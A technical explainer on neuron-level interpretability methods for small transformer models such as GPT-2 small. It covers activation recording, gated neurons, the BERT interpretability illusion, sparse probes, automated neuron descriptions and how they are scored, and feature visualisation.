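# Neuron-level interpretability methods for small models without circuit tracing

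## Neurons, small models and what circuit tracing requires

Neuron-level interpretability is the study of which inputs make a single unit in a neural network respond, what the unit adds to the network's output, and whether the network would behave differently without it. It is part of the field of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained networks into parts a person can understand. The basic neuron-level techniques need only the network's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) and some data. Since 2025, much of the field has moved to circuit tracing, which represents a model's computation on one prompt as a graph. Circuit tracing usually needs a second network trained to imitate parts of the first, and for many small models nobody has trained one.

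### From tokens to logits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer might have to continue the text "The keys near the cabinet", where the grammatical next word is "are", or "The key near the cabinet", where it is "is". The two prompts differ in one word. Both end with the singular noun "cabinet", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the plural prompt wrong.

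The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is one token, so both prompts have five. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, and this vector starts the residual stream at that token's position: a running sum to which every later part of the model adds its output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer i as

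r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). The final state of the stream is therefore a plain sum, with one term for each component that contributed, and a researcher can pull the terms apart again.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, then takes the weighted sum of a linear function of the vectors at those positions. In "The keys to the cabinet", the model predicts the verb at "cabinet", but the plural "s" is three positions earlier, at "keys", so at least one attention head has to carry the subject's number forward.

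An MLP block works on one position at a time. In OpenAI's GPT-2 it has two steps:

h = GELU(x W_in + b_in)

m = h W_out + b_out

The vector x is the residual stream at that position after normalisation. W_in expands it into a longer vector, GELU acts on each number separately, and W_out projects the result back to the width of the stream. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen have a gated MLP with two input matrices. It computes two long vectors from x, passes one through the nonlinearity, and multiplies the two vectors element by element to get h. W_out then projects h as before.

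The model normalises the stream before each block and again before the output. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division is not linear, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the normalised stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

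The usual measure of behaviour on a prompt pair like this one is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If "are" gets 14.0 and "is" gets 12.5 on the plural prompt, for example, the logit difference is 1.5, which makes "are" about 4.5 times as probable as "is", since e^1.5 ≈ 4.5. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, so the measure separates the choice of verb from effects such as a general increase in the odds of any verb. On the singular prompt, "is" is the right answer, so the order of subtraction reverses. When an experiment mixes the two prompts, it is safer to always use "are" minus "is", so that a positive value always means plural.

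Such agreement pairs are a standard test case. Arora and colleagues score their circuits by logit difference on four sets of these pairs, one of which has the same structure ("The secretaries near the cars"). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate circuit tracing in *circuit-tracer* with a graph for "The keys on the cabinet".

### Which numbers count as neurons

In a transformer, a neuron is one coordinate of h, the vector inside the MLP block after the nonlinearity and before the output projection. (In an image network, the word means one unit or channel.) Each neuron in GPT-2 has input weights, which determine how strongly it responds to x, and output weights, which form a fixed vector in the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), calls these the neuron's key and value. The neuron adds its activation times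 its value vector to the stream, and the MLP's output is the sum of these products plus a constant bias. A neuron in a gated MLP has two keys, one for each input matrix, but only one value.

The coordinates of m, the block's output vector, are close to arbitrary, though some researchers have studied them too. Once the weights absorb LayerNorm's learned scale and mean subtraction, rotating the entire residual stream and counter-rotating every matrix that touches it changes every coordinate of m but leaves the model's function the same. The architecture therefore gives no reason to study one coordinate of the stream over another.

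The same trick fails inside the MLP, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1), so the rotation has changed the function. The axes of h are therefore part of what the model computes, and there is a reason for training to align meaningful quantities with them. Such axes are called a privileged basis. On the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates, and they attribute this to the privileged basis. A privileged basis makes it possible for single neurons to be meaningful, but does not guarantee it.

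### How small is small

Researchers usually test these methods on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters in 12 layers, with 12 attention heads per layer (144 in all) and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. Each layer's MLP block has 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864. The input and output weights of those neurons make up nearly half of the model's parameters.

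"Small" has no agreed threshold, and a practical definition is more useful than a parameter count. A model is small if one researcher can record every activation and intervene on every component. GPT-2 small easily meets this definition. Its neuron activations over a million tokens of text come to about 37 billion numbers, or about 74 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on an ordinary disk. Removing each neuron in turn on one short prompt takes 36,864 runs of the model, which a single graphics processor can finish in minutes if the runs are batched.

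Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, and each run takes around 65 times as much compute, so the same sweep takes roughly 800 times as much in total. That is still possible for one prompt, but for a dataset of prompts a researcher would need shortcuts, such as ranking the neurons by gradient and intervening only on the highest-ranked ones.

### Why the field moved to learned features

Neurons were the obvious unit to study first, and they worked well in image networks. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), early work on those networks found circuits of neurons that seemed to represent meaningful visual concepts. Neurons in language models were harder to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A label such as "plural nouns" then describes only part of what the neuron does.

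The leading explanation is superposition: the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and lets the concepts overlap. A toy case shows how that can work. Take a vector of two numbers and three concepts, A, B and C, and give each concept a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

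The reading for a concept is the dot product of the vector with that concept's direction, with negative results set to zero. If only B is present, its reading is 1, and the dot products for A and C are −0.5, which become zero. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts without confusion, provided that only one concept is present at a time. If B and C occur together, the vector is (−1, 0) and each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. The drawback is that neither number represents a single concept, because the first changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them.

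Hanna and colleagues also complain that neuron activations are often nonzero, which makes it hard to decide when a neuron is "firing". GELU, for instance, gives small negative values where ReLU would give exactly zero.

Researchers responded by training a separate network that re-expresses a layer in more units, with far fewer of them active at once. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features in a large dictionary, often at least 32 times wider than the input. A transcoder takes an MLP block's input and learns to predict the block's output, also through a few active features. Arora and colleagues dispute that neurons were ever so much worse than learned features as a unit. Either way, learned features require an extra training run and only approximate the model.

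### What circuit tracing needs

To trace circuits, Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's MLP blocks with transcoders and call the result a replacement model. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed at the original model's values and add a correction for the transcoders' errors. The direct effect of one feature on the input of another is then linear, so an algorithm can compute it exactly and draw it as an edge in a graph. Without the corrections, their best replacement for an 18-layer research model agreed with the original's most likely next token on about half of a set of test prompts.

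The software for this is free, and Hanna and colleagues made it run on Google's free cloud notebooks for a 2-billion-parameter model. But it requires a transcoder for each MLP in the model under study. These transcoders must be fitted to that specific model, because they learn directions that result from one training run, and training the same architecture from another random start would produce different ones. Transcoders can sometimes be reused on a closely related model. The *circuit-tracer* package page, in a copy from a fork of the project, includes a demonstration that applies the transcoders of the base Gemma 2 2B to its instruction-tuned version.

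That page also lists the transcoder sets the library can load. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) supplies the sets for Gemma 3, in five model sizes. Two other sets are not on the list. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, hosts *gpt2sm-tres-dc*, a release by Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski for GPT-2 small, and the company BluelightAI offers cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP block, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder can also contribute to the output of every later block.

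| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124M) | yes | none listed |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 270M and 1B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | shown on 1.7B |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |

Neuronpedia reports that a newer version of the library can load any model in the widely used Transformers package if the user writes a short mapping. This removes a software obstacle but does not produce the transcoders.

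Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer set for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and a billion tokens of text, would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A set for the 9B model, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours. Whole suites take far more compute. Google DeepMind (2024) estimates that the first Gemma Scope, a large collection of sparse autoencoders, took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

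A model the size of GPT-2 small should need much less than 210 hours, so money is probably not the main obstacle. The greater burden is that researchers must train, tune and validate a second network before they can answer any question about the original, and repeat this for each new checkpoint or variant. Ameisen and colleagues note that their graphs can use raw MLP neurons instead, and expect that this would still yield "plenty of interesting insights".

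Advanced tools can also be used on small models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a new method to a four-layer model of 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. It splits the weight matrices, rather than the activations, into simple pieces, and trains the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on any one input. The method split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with about 205 used at each token position.

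The pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. With only the necessary ones active, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training compute. The decomposition also applies only to that model, so anyone with a different 67-million-parameter network would have to run the optimisation again. Neurons are already part of the network, so they need no such optimisation, and reading them introduces no reconstruction error.

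### Three different claims about a neuron

If a researcher calls a neuron in GPT-2 small "the plural neuron", they could be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that a neuron handles plural subjects could mean that the neuron is active when a plural noun is present. Activations recorded on a lot of text can support this, but they only show a correlation between the input and the neuron, not whether the neuron affects the output. The claim could also mean that the neuron pushes the output toward "are", which is true if adding its value vector to the residual stream raises the logit of "are" more than the logit of "is". Or it could mean that the model's choice of verb depends on the neuron, and testing that requires changing the activation and checking whether the logit difference changes. Zhang and colleagues sort methods along similar lines. Magnitude analysis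 scores components by the size of their activations, vocabulary projection multiplies a component's vector by the unembedding matrix, and causal attribution intervenes and measures the change.

In the keys and cabinet example, one of these claims can be true of a neuron while another is false. An early neuron at the position of "keys" might respond to every plural noun and have a value vector that doesn't directly raise the score for "are". The choice of verb could still depend on that neuron if a later attention head carries its signal to "cabinet". A late neuron might raise the score for "are" a lot, yet removing it might change very little because a dozen others have the same effect. Or it might raise the score equally on both prompts, in which case it cannot explain why the model treats them differently.

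There is some evidence on how badly the weaker claims predict the strongest one, but it comes from transcoder features, not neurons. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature one at a time and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's activation was the worst predictor of the change, its direct effect on the logits was better, and its total influence through all the paths in the graph was best.

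## Finding the inputs that activate a neuron

Researchers usually start studying a neuron by finding text that activates it. They run the model on a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the passages where the activation was highest. If most of them contain a plural noun, for example, "plural nouns" becomes the neuron's first label. This method takes little compute, but a label can fit all of the highest-activation passages and still describe only a small part of what the neuron responds to. The main alternative, feature visualisation, builds an input from scratch.

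### Recording activations

In GPT-2 small, one pass over the text covers all 36,864 neurons at once. The steps are:

1. Choose text that resembles the model's training data and comes from several sources. Set part of it aside for testing labels later.
2. Run the model on the text and read h, the vector of neuron activations, in every layer at every position.
3. For each neuron, keep a running list of the 20 highest activations and where they occurred. Allow one entry per document, because a single repetitive page can otherwise fill the list.
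4. Count how many activations fall into each part of the range, and plot the counts as a histogram.
5. Save a random sample of passages from each part of the range, including the low end.

None of this requires storing every activation. At 12 bytes an entry, the top-20 lists for the whole model take about 9 megabytes, so a researcher can search far more text than if every activation had to fit on disk.

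It helps to mark the token where the activation peaked and read mainly the text before it, because attention heads in GPT-2 only move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The cause may be well before the peak. For example, a neuron that fires at "cabinet" in "The keys near the cabinet" may be responding to "keys".

The histogram shows how often the neuron fires and how strongly. Most activations are near zero, so the counts need a logarithmic axis to make the rarer, larger activations visible. Deciding when the neuron counts as firing also requires a threshold, which is partly arbitrary if the histogram falls away smoothly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) sets the threshold by rank, keeping the 32, 64 or 128 largest activations in a layer at each token and treating the others as off. A fixed threshold would not have worked for every layer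 of Qwen3, because the kept activations grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

### Positive and negative activations

GELU never returns a value below about −0.17, so a neuron in GPT-2 can only be strongly active in the positive direction. The gated MLPs of Llama, Gemma and Qwen are different. A gated neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) × u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

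The vectors w_gate and w_up are the neuron's two keys, and σ is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, so the sign of a depends only on u.

For example, let w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1), and let σ be SiLU, as in Llama and Qwen. For x = (3, 3), σ(3) is about 2.86 and the activation is about 8.6. For x = (3, −3), the activation is about −8.6. For x = (−3, 3), the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about −0.4. The neuron therefore responds strongly to inputs along both (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so we cannot infer what one represents from what the other represents.

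Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the general result that a gated neuron's activation is most positive for inputs along w_gate + w_up and most negative along w_gate − w_up. They report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular in real models. Large positive and large negative activations were about equally common. They have opposite effects on the output because a negative activation reverses the neuron's value vector.

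For these reasons a researcher should treat each gated neuron as two units, with separate lists of top passages and separate labels. A neuron's positive and negative responses are sometimes related. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whose most positive activations came from text about the "east coast" and the "eastern Sierra", and whose most negative ones came from text about the Pacific Northwest. A single list ranked by absolute activation would have mixed the two sets of passages.

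### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a neuron's 20 strongest passages include 19 plural nouns. The researcher then checks a million tokens of new text, of which 50,000 are plural nouns, and counts every activation above 0.5 as firing. The results (invented for illustration) are:

| Activation | Tokens | Plural nouns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,800 | 1,260 | 70% |
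| 2 to 4 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 40% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 12,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
| All firings | 20,000 | 6,250 | 31% |

Precision and recall measure how well the neuron detects plural nouns. Precision is the share of its firings that are on plural nouns, and recall is the share of all plural nouns on which it fires. Precision is 95% in the top band, consistent with the first 20 passages, but only 31% over all firings. Recall over all firings is 12.5% (6,250 of 50,000 plural nouns).

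Plural nouns make up 5% of the text but 31% of the neuron's firings, so the label has some value. Still, "the plural neuron" would be a bad name, because the neuron might respond to one type of plural noun, such as household objects, along with several unrelated things.

The lower bands are hard to ignore because together they may produce most of the neuron's output. If the average activations in the four bands are 7, 5, 3 and 1.2, the top band accounts for only 3% of the neuron's total activation, and therefore for about 3% of what the neuron adds to the residual stream over the whole text.

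Researchers disagree somewhat about how much this matters in practice. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the largest activations at each token account for much of a model's behaviour, while Choi and colleagues sometimes saw behaviours that depended on neurons in the lower part of their range. The two findings are compatible, because an activation can be among the largest at its token and still be far below that neuron's maximum. The layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely, in Gemma 3 4B, has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 units once each is split by sign. If 64 of these units are active at each token, the average unit is active about 31,000 times in 10 million tokens, and a list of 20 passages covers a tiny fraction of those activations.

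The remedy is to sample from the whole range. Shabalin and Piotrowski sort a neuron's saved passages by peak activation, cut the list into ten equal groups, and draw one passage from each. In the invented example, each group would hold 2,000 firings, and the highest group would cover everything above 4. Only about 73% of that group are plural nouns, so even its passages would make the neuron look less selective for plural nouns than the top 20 would. However, a language model asked to match new passages to neurons did clearly worse with examples from this kind of sampling than with top examples.

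### The BERT illusion

Top examples also depend on which text the researcher used. The classic demonstration comes from Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering set, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they took the model's final vector at a special opening token and treated its 768 coordinates as the "neurons", rather than studying MLP neurons.

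The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from the question-answering set were statements that began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940", and those from the novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher using only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a label that failed on the other two.

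Annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to how sentences are arranged in BERT's vector space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could separate most of them. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often neighbours, and they resemble each other whether or not the direction means anything. Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons (82%). Some of the patterns also came from the annotators themselves, who differed widely in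 how many they found.

The result for random directions probably does not carry over to MLP neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates of the residual stream, where no axis has a special status, so there was little reason to expect these coordinates to do better than random directions. The dependence on data applies more generally, because a list of top passages can only include what is in the text searched. Some patterns did hold across datasets. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent along the neuron's range in all four datasets. Chance would give 1.7% in a single dataset and almost none in all four.

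Some MLP neurons may be less exposed to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next token. These neurons are more likely to behave consistently across contexts, and the paper draws its top prompts from at least two parts of a varied corpus. Even so, a neuron whose highest activations occur only in ordinary prose could be mislabeled. A simple precaution is to list the top passages separately for each source of text and to distrust any label that fits only one source.

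### Labelled tests

The search can also start from a concept. The researcher collects text with and without it, then looks for neurons whose activations differ between the two. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 concepts in seven of EleutherAI's Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Their tool was the sparse probe, a classifier that can use only k neurons:

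p = sigmoid(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_k a_k + b)

Here a₁ to a_k are the activations of the chosen neurons, and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The weights and b come from fitting the probe to labelled examples. When k is 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on one neuron.

Choosing the neurons is difficult because a single layer of GPT-2 small has about 4.8 billion possible sets of three. The usual shortcut is to rank neurons by the difference between their average activation on inputs with and without the concept, keep the top k, and fit the probe to those. Gurnee and colleagues add two better but slower methods. One starts with many neurons and repeatedly drops those with the smallest weights. The other finds the provably best set, which is feasible only for small k.

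The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a "politician" neuron. If all the text is people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will look like a politician neuron. If the negatives are random words, a neuron that responds to any person will also look like one. A test for plural nouns needs negatives that include singular nouns and words such as "runs", "bus" and "this", which end in "s" but are not plural nouns.

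Precision and recall then show how a neuron differs from the concept. High recall with low precision means that the neuron responds to something broader, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the concept was French text. In the Pythia models, early layers often spread a concept over several polysemantic neurons. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Gurnee and colleagues still decline to call those neurons monosemantic, because no test can rule out that they also respond to something else in untested text.

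A common score for probes is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If a neuron's activations are 5, 3 and 1 on three positive examples and 4, 0 and 0 on three negative ones, the positive example scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. A neuron unrelated to the concept would score 0.5. AUC needs no threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare the concept is, which will matter below.

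On 113 tasks of this type, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that single neurons averaged 0.81 to 0.86 in eight models, compared with 0.76 to 0.85 for the best single transcoder feature. They chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which inflates both sets of scores.

Searching many neurons can also produce a high score by chance. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples and random labels, the average neuron has an AUC of 0.5, but the best of 36,864 neurons would reach about 0.67 if their activations were independent. Choosing the neuron on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes this problem.

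Testing on held-out data doesn't rule out memorisation if the same words appear in both the training and test sets. If most of the plural nouns are "people" and "years", a neuron that responds only to those two words will score well even though it doesn't track plurality. A control task measures how much a probe gains this way. The researcher gives every word a random but fixed label, so that "people" might always count as positive and "years" always as negative, and repeats the search. Since the labels are meaningless, a probe can only succeed by memorising words. The gap between the real score and the control score is therefore better evidence than the real score alone.

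A probe over thousands of neurons can do well on both tasks. A single-neuron probe fits only one weight and one threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that sparse probes lack the capacity to memorise. But choosing one neuron out of 36,864 is also fitting, so the control should include that selection step. Two other checks are to test the neuron on words that were not in the first set and to repeat the search on an untrained network.

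### The bigram test

In the same work, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed how far a probe score and a list of top examples can diverge. They took 1,500 common bigrams (two-word phrases), such as "social security". For each, they collected 1,600 passages that ended with the phrase, 800 that had the second word without the first, and 800 that had the first without the second. They looked in the first six layers for neurons and transcoder features that could pick out the full phrase.

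Transcoder features scored higher, but neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988. As a check, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the passage of ordinary web text that most strongly activated each chosen unit. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the target phrase for 75.6% of the bigrams when the unit was a transcoder feature and for 0.0% when it was a neuron.

The two numbers differ partly because they seem to measure different things. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't give a probe size for the 0.988, but in their results by layer for Gemma 3 4B, single neurons average 0.85 to 0.89 and probes of eight neurons average 0.98 to 0.99. The 0.988 therefore looks more like the result for a small group of neurons, while the 0.0% is for the single best neuron. Eight neurons that each carry a little information about "social security" can identify it together even if none of them is mainly about it.

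The tests also use different text. Every passage in the probe's data contains at least one of the two words, so the probe doesn't measure how the neuron responds to other text. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2 on "social security", 1 on either word alone, and 9 on legal citations. Its AUC on the bigram data would be a perfect 1.0, because its activation is always higher on the phrase than on either word alone, but the passages of web text that activate it most would all be legal citations.

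A match is even less likely when the phrase is rare. The least common phrases in the test occurred about three times per million tokens. If a neuron fired on all three occurrences and on only one in a thousand of the other tokens, 99.7% of its firings would still be on tokens outside the phrase.

The same divergence occurs among transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two kinds for Qwen3 4B that had about the same AUC on the bigrams, but the top passage contained the phrase for 21.7% of the features of one kind and 2.6% of the other. A good probe score thus shows that a layer's activations contain information about a concept, but not that any unit is dedicated to it. A researcher who wants to name a neuron after a phrase also has to check the neuron on ordinary text.

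### Machine-written descriptions

The human expert in Choi and colleagues' study took 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, one person would need about 2,200 hours, or about a year of full-time work, to read passages for 36,864 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead had GPT-4 read the passages for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2.

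GPT-4 first received passages in which a neuron was active, with the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. Then, given only the description and some passages, it predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

For example, for the description "plural nouns" and the text "The keys near the cabinet", the predicted activations might be 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. If the real activations, on the same scale, are 0, 8, 0, 0, 4, the correlation is 0.875. This score is high even though the description doesn't explain why the neuron fires on "cabinet".

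In a post with the same title, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. According to Choi and colleagues, the average was 0.151. GPT-4 also did worse than human writers. OpenAI released descriptions for GPT-2 small too, an obvious starting point for work on that model. However, according to a copy of the project's notes on the software index Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI discovered in August 2023 that it had mistakenly run the models with a slightly different version of GELU. The activations behind the descriptions therefore differ from the ones GPT-2 normally produces, so anyone who uses the descriptions should check them against freshly recorded activations.

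Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had a language model list words and phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired, and checked whether it fit the description. The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the text on which they fired matched the description. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

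These figures are somewhat harsh, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, so very weak responses could count as errors. They also calculated the shares on sentences they had selected for the test, and the shares would differ in ordinary text. But their main criticism holds, because they could explain why the original scores missed so many errors.

Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the error lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the passages. The top five won't contain it unless it appears near "2000". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description almost always gets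 the same score as the right one.

Choi and colleagues at Transluce made the process cheaper and raised the scores. For each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model wrote 25 candidate descriptions of the neuron's positive activations and 25 of its negative ones. A second model selected the highest-scoring description for each sign. On 100 random neurons, the machine's descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The method cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, which would be about $1,700 for GPT-2 small.

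The absolute scores depend heavily on the model that makes the predictions, so a score of 0.61 is hard to interpret without knowing which model was used. Transluce had fine-tuned its own for the task. When it used an ordinary language model instead, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, though the machine's was still higher. Scoring relied on 20 top passages and five random ones, so it mostly ignored the rest of the activation range. Transluce's users also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that activated on unrelated text.

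### Scoring the scores

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested which of 18 scores can be trusted, using two sanity checks. The first randomly removes half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The second adds labels where the concept is absent, which makes it too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". "Animal" also fits every picture on which the neuron fires, so a test that uses only top examples can't distinguish the two labels. Conversely, the neuron fires on every dog, so a test that uses only pictures fitting the label can't distinguish "dog" from "pet". (Like Huang and colleagues, they treat the label as the detector, which swaps the meanings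 of precision and recall.) A better score is intersection over union, which is the number of pictures where the label fits and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

AUC fails the checks because it can barely change when half of a concept's labels are removed. Suppose a concept occurs in 100 of 10,000 inputs and a neuron fires on exactly those 100. Removing half the concept's labels leaves 50 positives and 9,950 negatives. The positives still rank above 9,900 of the negatives and tie with the other 50, so AUC falls only from 1 to 0.997. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5, and correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71.

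Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), intersection over union, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve). Bills and colleagues and Transluce both used correlation, but they computed it on a mixture of top and random passages. Correlation fails on such a mixture because wrong labels on rare inputs are unlikely to affect the score. Passing is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues don't claim that it proves a score reliable.

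With a small model, researchers can often avoid the sampling problem by computing F1 or the correlation over every token in the held-out text, if a program can check the label, as a part-of-speech tagger can for "plural nouns". For the invented neuron above, F1 is 0.18 and intersection over union is 0.10. These scores are a fairer summary than the count of 19 out of 20 top passages.

Even a perfect score would only establish an association on the text the researcher used. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word should start with a capital letter, or be part of a count of sentences. Its top passages, histogram and probe scores would be the same in both cases. Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts to test whether the well-described neurons in GPT-2 XL had the role their descriptions implied, and found no evidence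 that they did.

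## Feature visualisation: synthesising an input that activates a neuron

Feature visualisation adjusts an input step by step until a chosen neuron responds strongly, so it is not limited to existing data. Researchers developed the method for image networks, and nearly all the evidence on its accuracy comes from those networks. In tests with people, the synthetic images have usually been less informative than photographs that activate the same unit, and at best equally informative.

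### The objective and the loop

Another name for the method is activation maximisation. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use a general form of the objective, which for a single neuron is

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on the image x, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The network's own weights stay fixed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, search for x* with a loop of 1,000 steps:

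1. Start with random noise.
2. Shift, rescale or rotate the image slightly, by a random amount.
3. Run the network and read the neuron's activation.
4. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which gives the effect of making each pixel slightly brighter.
5. Change the image a little in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
6. Return to step 2.

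Training uses the same kind of gradient to change the weights while the input stays fixed. The loop only finds a local maximum, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

The researcher also has to decide what a(x) measures. A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in the image, and the filter's outputs together form a channel. A neuron objective maximises the output at one position, which gives a single instance of the pattern. A channel objective maximises the average over all positions, which tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern.

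For a neuron in the final layer, Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the logit rather than the probability, because the probability can also rise when the other logits fall. With two classes, logits of 5 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 1 and −4.

A diversity objective optimises several images together and subtracts a penalty for each pair that looks alike. This is useful for a polysemantic neuron, because optimising a single image might find only one of the things the neuron responds to. If the penalty's weight is too high, the images will differ in ways that don't affect the neuron's activation.

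In a vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image, the clarity of the picture may depend on which numbers the researcher treats as neurons. Zhu and Cangelosi use coordinates of the residual stream, the hidden states between layers. There is less reason to expect a clear picture from one of these coordinates than from an MLP neuron.

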